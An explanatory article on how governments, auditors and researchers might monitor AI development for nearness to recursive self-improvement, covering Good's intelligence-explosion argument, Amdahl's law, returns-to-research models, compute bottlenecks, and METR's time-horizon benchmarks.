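# Monitoring AI development for nearness to recursive self-improvement

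## Recursive self-improvement and the case for watching for it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same, without needing human researchers. It has not happened yet, but AI systems already do a good deal of the work of building their successors, and governments, auditors and researchers have begun to ask how an outsider could tell how close the process is. Their proposals include tests of models, measurements inside companies, assessments by outsiders, official registers of projects, and checks on what developers declare.

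### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company or state project that trains such models. The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Software, rather than a person, sets these strengths, called weights, during training. It repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them.

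Before any of that, somebody needs an idea, such as a different mix of data or a change to the training procedure. Researchers test ideas in small experiments because a full-sized attempt is too expensive for an untested idea. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick what to try next. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's frontier models, come years apart. Progress in between comes largely from making something bigger, finding out what fails and fixing it.

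The ideas that survive go into a large training run called pre-training, in which the developer exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The processing used in training is called compute and is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

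Pre-training produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, which the developer then refines in post-training. People rate the model's answers, or a program checks its mathematics and code, and the training rewards the answers that score well. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They also turn the model into an "agent" by adding software that lets it use tools, make plans and work through long tasks.

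The next stage is deployment. The public sees external deployment, which is the release of a product. Internal deployment, which often starts earlier, is a developer's use of a model for its own work, including the next round of ideas, code and experiments.

### From Good's machine to automated research

The idea that machines might take over this cycle predates the technology. Irving John Good (1965), a mathematician who had worked alongside the computing pioneer Alan Turing, gave the classic version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He developed the paper from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, and the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the key passage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues,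 such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The early steps are hard to fault, since they follow from the definition. The weak step is the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or need a decade to do it, and each further improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good gives no rate of improvement, and without one we can't tell an explosion from a series of gains that shrinks and stops. He also got the timing wrong. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes him as thinking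 it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century.

Good also required more of the machine than the argument needs. To build its successor, a system has to be good at AI research, but it could be mediocre at many other things. There also doesn't have to be a single first machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", imagined a "seed AI" that sets off the explosion, but the process now under discussion looks more like a company gradually handing its whole research operation over to software. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is in that case. He doubts that a closed loop of models, all with the same training, would have enough variety in its inputs to keep improving, and compares it to the howl of a microphone too near its own speaker. His objection is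 strongest for open-ended research. He accepts that models have become much better at code, where a program can check the answer.

AI research automation is the use of AI to carry out any part of AI research and development, and it comes in degrees. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with AI company staff, officials and academics. The report arranges the tasks in four levels. The lowest is software and hardware engineering. The second is conducting experiments, and the third is thinking up experiments and drawing lessons from them. The highest is strategy, which means choosing directions and deciding what matters. AI would have to do all four for research to run without people.

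Anthropic's account of its own history resembles the lower part of that ladder. Until 2023 its staff wrote code themselves. From 2023 they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they let agents write and edit whole files. By 2026 agents were running code and passing hours of work to other agents. The last stage on the company's timeline is "closing the loop", dated "20XX?".

People who agree on this history still disagree about how to interpret it. Some at the Georgetown workshop saw the beginnings of Good's feedback loop, while others saw better tools, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper ledgers to spreadsheets.

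### Why governments would want notice

One reason to watch for it is that released products are a poor guide to what AI companies have built. Toner and colleagues found that frontier companies routinely use their best new models for research before releasing them. A workshop participant from one company described using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. If research automation becomes a company's main competitive advantage, the company has good reason to keep its best model to itself for longer, and a regulator who tests only released products will be testing an older generation. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that outsiders know least about these internally deployed systems. Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise", in which progress accelerates greatly inside companies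 with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside them and the effects arrive all at once.

Speed is another concern. Faster AI research does not automatically speed up work on laws, software repairs or vaccines. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, which brought a marked jump in hacking ability, and considers what would happen if jumps of that size came every week or every day. Defenders who need months to respond to each one would never catch up. Developers could also lose control of their systems. As AI does more of the research, the work becomes harder for people to follow, and competition leaves them less time to follow it. Companies would then understand their systems less just as the systems became more capable, making it harder to meet Good's condition about keeping the machine under control.

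Most of what outsiders know comes from what companies choose to publish. Toner and colleagues call these releases "patchy, voluntary" and explain that they stay that way because collecting the data takes effort that brings a company little reward, some of it would help competitors, and companies looking for investors have a motive to share the parts that suit their story. Anthropic published figures on its own automation in the months before a stock market listing at which, as Salvaggio notes, it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The figures may well be right, but outsiders can't confirm that from the figures alone. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post presenting IFP's proposals, much of the best information "remains inside company walls", and the first transparency laws, in California and the European Union, do little about research automation.

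One objection to monitoring is that the acceleration may never come, and governments would then have built instruments with nothing to detect. The workshop participants were widely split on how likely the extreme scenarios are, but they broadly agreed that such scenarios are possible and worth preparing for now. IFP adds an argument that should appeal to sceptics. If AI causes serious disruption and nobody has good information, politicians may resort to crude measures such as a broad ban on new data centres. Good monitoring could show that nothing unusual is happening, which would help anyone arguing against a ban.

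### An early proposal for government monitoring

The case for official monitoring predates the current worry. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments were trying to make AI policy without the kind of data they had in other areas, such as inflation figures for finance ministries and traffic counts for transport planners. For AI, governments relied on panels of experts, which Whittlestone and Clark judged too ad hoc and too slow. Facial recognition and deepfakes had caught officials off guard, even though the underlying technologies had been in research and development for well over a decade.

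Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes. They wanted governments to do both for two broad subjects.

- Systems already in use. Governments would test these continuously for bias, robustness and other traits. The model was a 2019 exercise in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in performance between demographic groups.
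- New capabilities. Governments would count research papers, follow scores on standard tests, judge how mature a technology was in fields such as medicine or security, and track the inputs to AI: compute, data, talent and money.

Inputs to AI development, such as compute, are the most important thing to monitor for recursive self-improvement. Whittlestone and Clark expected that they would sometimes give earlier warning than test scores. Researchers had found that language models improve fairly predictably with the compute that goes into them, so an official who knows where large amounts of compute are in use has some idea of who is about to have a powerful model.

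Governments lacked the people for this as well as the data. The paper recommends that they build expertise in-house, set the objectives themselves and keep the core datasets and tools, while contracting out some of the technical work. It suggests starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a decision that a department has to make. It warns against creating a "measurement body" that produces reports but doesn't inform any decisions. If governments did none of this, the paper predicts, the gap in knowledge between companies and the state would widen, surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking, and privately funded measurement schemes would serve private interests.

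The prediction about the gap has held up well. In 2026, IFP judged policymakers "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" the pace of AI research automation.

In a footnote to their proposal, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments would look only at what an ordinary customer could find out, and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. This limitation has grown more serious with time. The approach works tolerably for a face recognition product, but not for a model that nobody outside the company can buy, or for finding out how much of the company's research that model is doing. *When AI builds itself*, which Clark later wrote with a co-author, acknowledges this, arguing that public tests cannot reveal how far AI is speeding up AI development and that the question needs direct evidence from inside the companies. The essay includes some of that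 evidence, but the company it describes chose and published it.

### Several imperfect sources, read together

No single measurement will settle how close AI development is to running without people. Toner and colleagues therefore propose several kinds of indicator, which they treat as "distinct vantage points" with different weaknesses. Weather services similarly combine barometers, balloons, radar and satellites. None of these instruments is perfect, but together they give a usable picture because they go wrong in different ways.

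Tests of models can give early notice because a model must be able to do a task before anyone hands it over, but test tasks are tidier than real research. Records from inside a company, such as how it divides its research spending or how large a task its staff will delegate to an AI system, reflect real work, but they tend to change late and companies are reluctant to share them. Researchers see the work firsthand, but their impressions are sometimes wrong. Compute shows where a large training run could be taking place but reveals little about the results.

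Comparing indicators can reveal more than looking at each one alone. If test scores climb while staff delegate no larger tasks to AI than before, the tests probably don't measure whatever is limiting the research. If delegation grows quickly while a company's released models don't improve, the company may have a better model that it has not released. These comparisons depend on the sources failing for different reasons. If outsiders get test results, usage records and staff interviews through the same company, that company can cut off all three with one decision to withhold information.

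A network of this kind has three jobs to do:

- Tracking capability: finding out what models can do and how much of the research they are doing.
- Registering projects: keeping an official record of developers, models, training runs or data centres, which those responsible must enter and keep current.
- Verifying declarations: checking by independent means that what developers have declared is true and complete.

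Doing one of these does not accomplish the others, though it is easy to assume it does. An honest registration of a training run does not show whether the finished model can do research, and a thorough test of that model does not show whether a rival has a stronger one that it never declared. Completeness is the hardest to check, because it requires looking for projects that nobody has pointed out. Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Their inputs have many innocent uses, and a developer that continued in secret while others paused could take the lead. IFP wants US government and industry to build a single fully verifiable data centre, along with test facilities and prize competitions for the necessary technology, which suggests that this work is still at an early stage.

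### The position in late 2026

Developers now say that the process has begun. In one week of September 2026, two of the leading companies separately disclosed that AI was doing a growing share of the work on its own next version (Barrett, 2026, *AI is now building its own successor*). Anthropic put Claude's part at about a quarter of its model research and development, under human supervision (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). In November, Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reported OpenAI's first "High" rating for self-improvement. Leaders at both companies have estimated that full automation could come by 2028, and in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to pace it. People still direct the work. Anthropic writes of recursive self-improvement,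 "We are not there yet". It says the remaining gap is in judgement, because Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled researcher or better but is still much weaker at deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

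## The feedback loop and the quantities that would show it closing

A company can hand much of its research to AI and still not speed up by much, because the work that people keep then sets the pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to programs that benefit only partly from extra processors. For research, let f be the share of the work that AI does, counted in the hours people used to spend on it, and let s be the number of times faster AI does that share. A project that used to take one year now takes 1 − f years for the human part plus f/s for the automated part, so the overall speed-up is

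S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI works ten times faster than people. A project then goes 1.8 times faster if AI does half the work, and 5.3 times faster if it does nine-tenths. Infinitely fast AI would raise those figures only to 2 and 10. Once AI is fast, the speedup depends mainly on how much work is left to people. Anthropic estimates Claude's part in its research at about a quarter. If that figure were the share of the work Claude does, even infinitely fast AI would make the research only about 1.3 times faster.

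A monitor could easily misread f. In the nine-tenths example, the human tenth of the work fills 53% of the shortened schedule, so a monitor relying on timesheets would conclude that AI had taken over less than half. The formula also assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but researchers who can get code with almost no effort will write more of it and run more experiments. And the tasks that AI takes first may be the easiest, in which case its early progress would be a poor guide to how it will do on the rest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, where the low branches are easier to pick than the top of the tree.

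### How each doubling compares with the last

Amdahl's law gives the gain from one level of automation. It leaves out the feedback from better AI to faster research. The simplest model of the loop supposes that AI already does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given amount of compute yields, and let R be all the research effort so far. Then

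A = R^r

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

AI supplies the effort, so R grows at a rate proportional to A. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before it, but from a workforce twice the size, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

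2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the difference in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an AI that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the first of these and four AIs need four and a half months for the second. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and the time per doubling keeps shrinking.

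With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the equations give infinitely many doublings of efficiency within 55 months. Real software would hit physical limits first, and r would fall towards zero as the software approached them. Nobody knows how far off those limits are. Progress could still be dangerously fast with r below 1. At r = 0.7, starting from a one-month doubling, Forethought calculates that software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

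### How long a monitor would have to watch

To tell r = 1.2 from r = 0.8, a monitor has to detect whether each doubling takes 11% less time than the last or 19% more. Efficiency measurements are much noisier than that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws on an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The standard error is roughly 30%, even for an average over eleven years.

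Suppose, generously, that a monitor could time each doubling with a standard error of 30%, that the errors were independent, and that r stayed constant. A monitor that fitted a trend to the logarithms of the doubling times would then need six doublings to keep the chance of mistaking either case for the other below 5%. It would need three doublings with 10% errors and eight with 50% errors.

If the first doubling takes six months, the first six take about 27 months at r = 1.2 and 58 months at r = 0.8. After those six doublings in the accelerating case, the software would be 64 times as efficient and half of the 55 months would have passed, so waiting to see the curve bend is a bad plan.

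Duplicated effort makes the bend harder to see. People working in parallel repeat some of each other's work, and AI systems may do the same, but the simple model assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much. If doubling the workforce raises the pace of research by only 41%, the same measured r gives ratios of 0.94 and 1.09 between doublings instead of 0.89 and 1.19, and the monitor with 30% errors needs nine doublings. Epoch AI called parallelizability, the degree to which adding workers speeds up research, "critical and overlooked" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

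### What the record of human research implies

A monitor can estimate r while people still do most of the research. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI's analysts compared that progress with the number of researchers in the field and got an r of 1.4. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take language-model efficiency and research inputs to both triple each year, which makes r about 1.

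| Basis of the estimate | Central r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Pooled, with most weight on the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Language-model training against staff and chips | about 1 | not given | Cunningham and colleagues |
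| All AI software, as hardware grows | none | 1–4 | Forethought |
| All AI software, with hardware fixed | none | 0.5–2 | Forethought |

Nearly every range includes 1, so the record does not settle whether AI research is above or below that threshold. The 1-to-4 estimate also depends heavily on judgement. Forethought raises the measured values by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, and by up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. It then lowers the result because the historical gains came while researchers had increasing amounts of hardware for experiments.

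Most of the uncertainty in r comes from its numerator, the growth in efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4, so r, the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors, is 1.07. Other analysts, who count only gains that would appear at any scale of training, estimate that efficiency grows about 9% a year. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, which covers all software improvements, is tenfold a year. With the same growth in staff, these two estimates give an r of 0.1 and 2.7 respectively.

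Staff numbers are becoming a worse proxy for research effort, whose growth is the denominator of r. They were a fair proxy when people did all the work, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A monitor who counts only employees will now understate the growth in effort and so overstate r.

### While people still do part of the work

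The r model assumes full automation, which has not arrived. Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, lets the automated share rise gradually and finds that an explosion needs two kinds of progress at once, each with a rate of return above 1. Efficiency has to improve, or a fixed number of AI workers is spread over more and more tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do also has to grow, or the tasks left to humans limit the pace.

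His central estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. For capability it is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He bases the capability estimate on the growth in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes just under half of that growth to software. On his figures, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This assumes that tasks are hard for AI only because they are long, so a quick decision about which project to drop would count as easy. It also assumes that 96 test tasks have the same spread of lengths as real research.

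Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. He also finds, more usefully for a monitor, that knowing efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would together remove 24%.

His model relaxes Amdahl's law by letting tasks partly substitute for one another. With nine-tenths of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, research could run at about 370 times the human-only rate, whereas the strict law caps it at 10 times. So a monitor who knew f exactly would still need to know how far researchers can work around the tasks that aren't automated.

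Cunningham and colleagues ask more narrowly whether the loop is strong enough today to sustain acceleration. They multiply r by the extra research effort that better AI brings and by the extra capability that better algorithms bring. If the product exceeds 1, acceleration sustains itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on a single scale, and estimate its response to better algorithms at about 6.5. With r at 1, one more point on the index, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to raise research effort by about 15% for the product to reach 1.

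The economists estimate that the actual figure is 9% a point. Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview put their own speed-up at four times, and the economists spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At 9%, the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs. The economists think the staff's figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But the gain may have come unevenly. If all of it had come in the last eight points, the figure would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

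In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, say the most uncertain link is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some writers apply it to any feedback at all and others only to fully autonomous or ever-faster growth. The difference between full autonomy and ever-faster growth matters for monitoring because AI could do all the research while progress slowed down, and in Tadepalli's model progress can explode while people still do some of the research.

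### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

So far research effort has meant only labour. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if the number of chips stays fixed while AI workers multiply, those workers could end up waiting for the same machines. Whitfill and Wu (2025) add compute as a second input in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a company can swap one input for the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker.

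When σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for missing experiments, through better designs and better choices about what to run, and an explosion requires only that r be above 1. When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require improvements to get so much easier to find as the field advances that even a constant human workforce could cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

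One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute had become much cheaper and the companies had bought far more of it per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. This suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.

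But researchers may need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the current best model, and those have become more expensive as the best models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for that, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The same dataset therefore supports opposite conclusions depending on what counts as an experiment.

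The data are too weak to support a strong conclusion anyway. Headcounts include sales and operations staff. To estimate research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the calculation, but a ratio that changed over the decade could make the result unreliable, particularly in the version with near-frontier experiments.

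Those who doubt the bottleneck point out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that small runs can predict large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models with less than a thousandth of its compute. Prompting and the software around a model also take little compute to improve. But more efficient experiments don't help if they have to keep up with the best model, since the same advances let developers train a more capable one. A study that Tadepalli cites provides some evidence for this worry. Researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. That may mean that software progress needs growing compute, or, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, that developers looked for algorithms that work at large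 scale because they planned to train at large scale.

Training also takes time, and adding AI researchers doesn't directly shorten a run that lasts for months. Forethought expects developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. In that case, training time would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

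### Four pictures of automation

Experts at the Georgetown workshop often talked past each other because they pictured the course of automation differently. Toner and colleagues described four of these scenarios. In the explosion, AI takes over more and more tasks, and its boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. By Amdahl's law, a thousandfold boost leaves people with at most a thousandth of the original work. In the fizzle, automation also keeps rising, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early. In the Amdahl scenario, AI never masters certain activities, such as devising whole research programmes or running data centres, and people keep the pace manageable. In the expanding pie, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people stay central even if research moves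 very fast.

The automated share, f, looks much the same at first in all four scenarios. An explosion and a fizzle differ in r, which a count of automated tasks does not measure. The Amdahl scenario becomes visible only when the share of work left to humans stops shrinking. The expanding pie is visible only if somebody keeps the list of tasks current. If the list dated from 2023, f could approach 100% while researchers were as busy as ever with work that nobody had thought to list.

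Toner and colleagues doubt that better data will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away awkward evidence. At the time of the workshop, for example, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the tools and predicted a quick fix. A monitor can reduce this problem by getting both sides to write down their predictions before each measurement.

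### Gain, hardness and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines several of these ideas in a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. An epidemic grows when each case causes more than one other. AI improvement amplifies itself when each gain in research ability leads to more than an equal gain in the next development cycle. The number is

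χa / σ

Here a is the gain, meaning how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research. Closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that reaches the successor model after testing, integration and training. Hardness, for which Burtsev also uses the letter σ, is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult. In the simple model above, a and χ are both 1 and hardness is 1/r, so the reproduction number is r. If only half of the gain reached the successor, r would have to exceed 2 for the reproduction number to exceed 1.

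More money or chips speed up progress but don't move the threshold unless they also change the gain, the closure or the hardness. The speed of progress therefore doesn't show by itself whether the loop has closed. A rich company can advance quickly below the threshold, and a company that has just crossed it may still progress at an ordinary pace, because amplification starts from zero and builds slowly.

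The delay between an improvement and its return as better research limits how fast a lead can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a small lead takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however much research a company does. Halving the delay halves this minimum, so a shorter development cycle is worth watching for in its own right.

In Burtsev's simulations, the time it takes to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it depends heavily on the gain. It takes 72 years without feedback, about 12 years with a gain of 3, and less than six months with a gain of 15. He picked these values to show different kinds of behaviour, and no measurement yet shows which is realistic. In some runs the reproduction number rises above 1 for a while and then falls back as progress gets harder, so a single reading above 1 would not prove that an explosion was under way.

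He also shows that a loop can close across an industry before it closes in any one company. If two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each passes improvements worth 0.4 to the other through papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, their combined number is 1.1, but an auditor who examined each developer separately would pass both.

### What to measure

Outsiders can already estimate some of the necessary quantities, at least roughly:

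- Efficiency growth, from the compute or price needed to reach a fixed test score. For openly available models the prices are public. For the best models, outsiders have had little reliable data on training compute since 2024.
- Growth in staff and chips. Headcounts are approximately public, but they mix researchers with everyone else.
- The length and kind of research task that AI can complete, from tests.

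Companies hold the records for others, or could start keeping them:

- The share of research work that still needs people, in pre-AI hours and on a task list that somebody keeps current.
- Spending on research, split between staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the AI share.
- Closure, from the fraction of AI-produced improvements that end up in the next model.
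- Delay, from the dates on which each model starts to help with research on its successor. Public release dates can be months late.

The rest take experiments or several development cycles to work out:

- Gain, meaning the extra research output from a better model. Staff surveys give a loose idea, and a trial that assigned models to teams at random would give a better one.
- Substitution between labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of each, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
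- Hardness, from the rise in total effort needed for each further doubling of efficiency.
- Transfer between developers, which would take records from several companies at once.

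## Testing models on AI research tasks

The most direct way to find out how much research a model could take over is to give it research tasks and score the results. Outsiders with access to the model can do this without the company's records. The main weakness is that the tests measure only the kinds of work that somebody has managed to turn into a test.

### Building a test

In one of METR's tasks, the model has to make a slow program for simulating past share trades run faster while keeping all its functions. This takes a human programmer about eight hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The instructions have to contain everything relevant, because neither the model nor the people who attempt the task know the project. Each attempt takes place on a computer that already has the necessary code, data and tools. When the attempt ends, a scoring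 program checks the result.

METR measures how hard each task is by paying skilled people to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. These people are new to the work, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the code might need much less time.

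Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model needs a "scaffold", the software that turns it into an agent. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then it runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. METR ran the same tasks on its old testing software and on a replacement. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that, with the switch to the new software, the length of tasks OpenAI's o3 could handle fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The difference in task scores was statistically significant only for o3.

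### Three early benchmarks

In November 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a training script run faster. METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. Given two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. Given eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and given 32 hours, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

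OpenAI's MLE-bench, from October 2024, reuses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The old leaderboards already contain human scores to compare with the agents' scores. OpenAI's best agent, which used the o1-preview model, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests.

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Their work is graded on 8,316 separate items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the agents, at 21%. On three of the papers, o1 scored 27%, while researchers with doctoral training scored 41% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts.

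A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them. RE-Bench is close to saturated. Its problems are now part of METR's larger suite, and METR wrote in January 2026 that even this suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. MLE-bench had some room left that month, when the agent ML-Master 2.0 won medals in 56% of the contests. PaperBench's first scores are badly out of date. When they came out, o1 could complete tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, while the best models of late 2026 can complete tasks that take about a week.

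### From task times to a time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks have no common unit. A model that gets 21% on PaperBench isn't necessarily better than one that gets 17% on MLE-bench. METR's time horizon uses human working time as the unit instead.

METR first times skilled people on each task, then runs the model on all the tasks and records which attempts succeed. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

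p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls each time the task length doubles. The horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half, because the exponent is zero when t equals h. The fitted β and h are the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks, ten at each of four lengths.

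| Time people need | Successes out of 10 | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 70% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 37% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 12% |

The best fit has β at about 0.71 and h at about 140 minutes, so the model's 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 20 minutes. On the same curve, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 36 minutes. METR publishes both time horizons and calculates their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs.

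A model with a horizon of 140 minutes can succeed consistently on some 140-minute tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon was once estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

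### Results from 2023 to late 2026

METR's estimates have risen from minutes to days in under four years. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, discusses Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The latest figure in the table below comes from The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Reported by |
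|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR |
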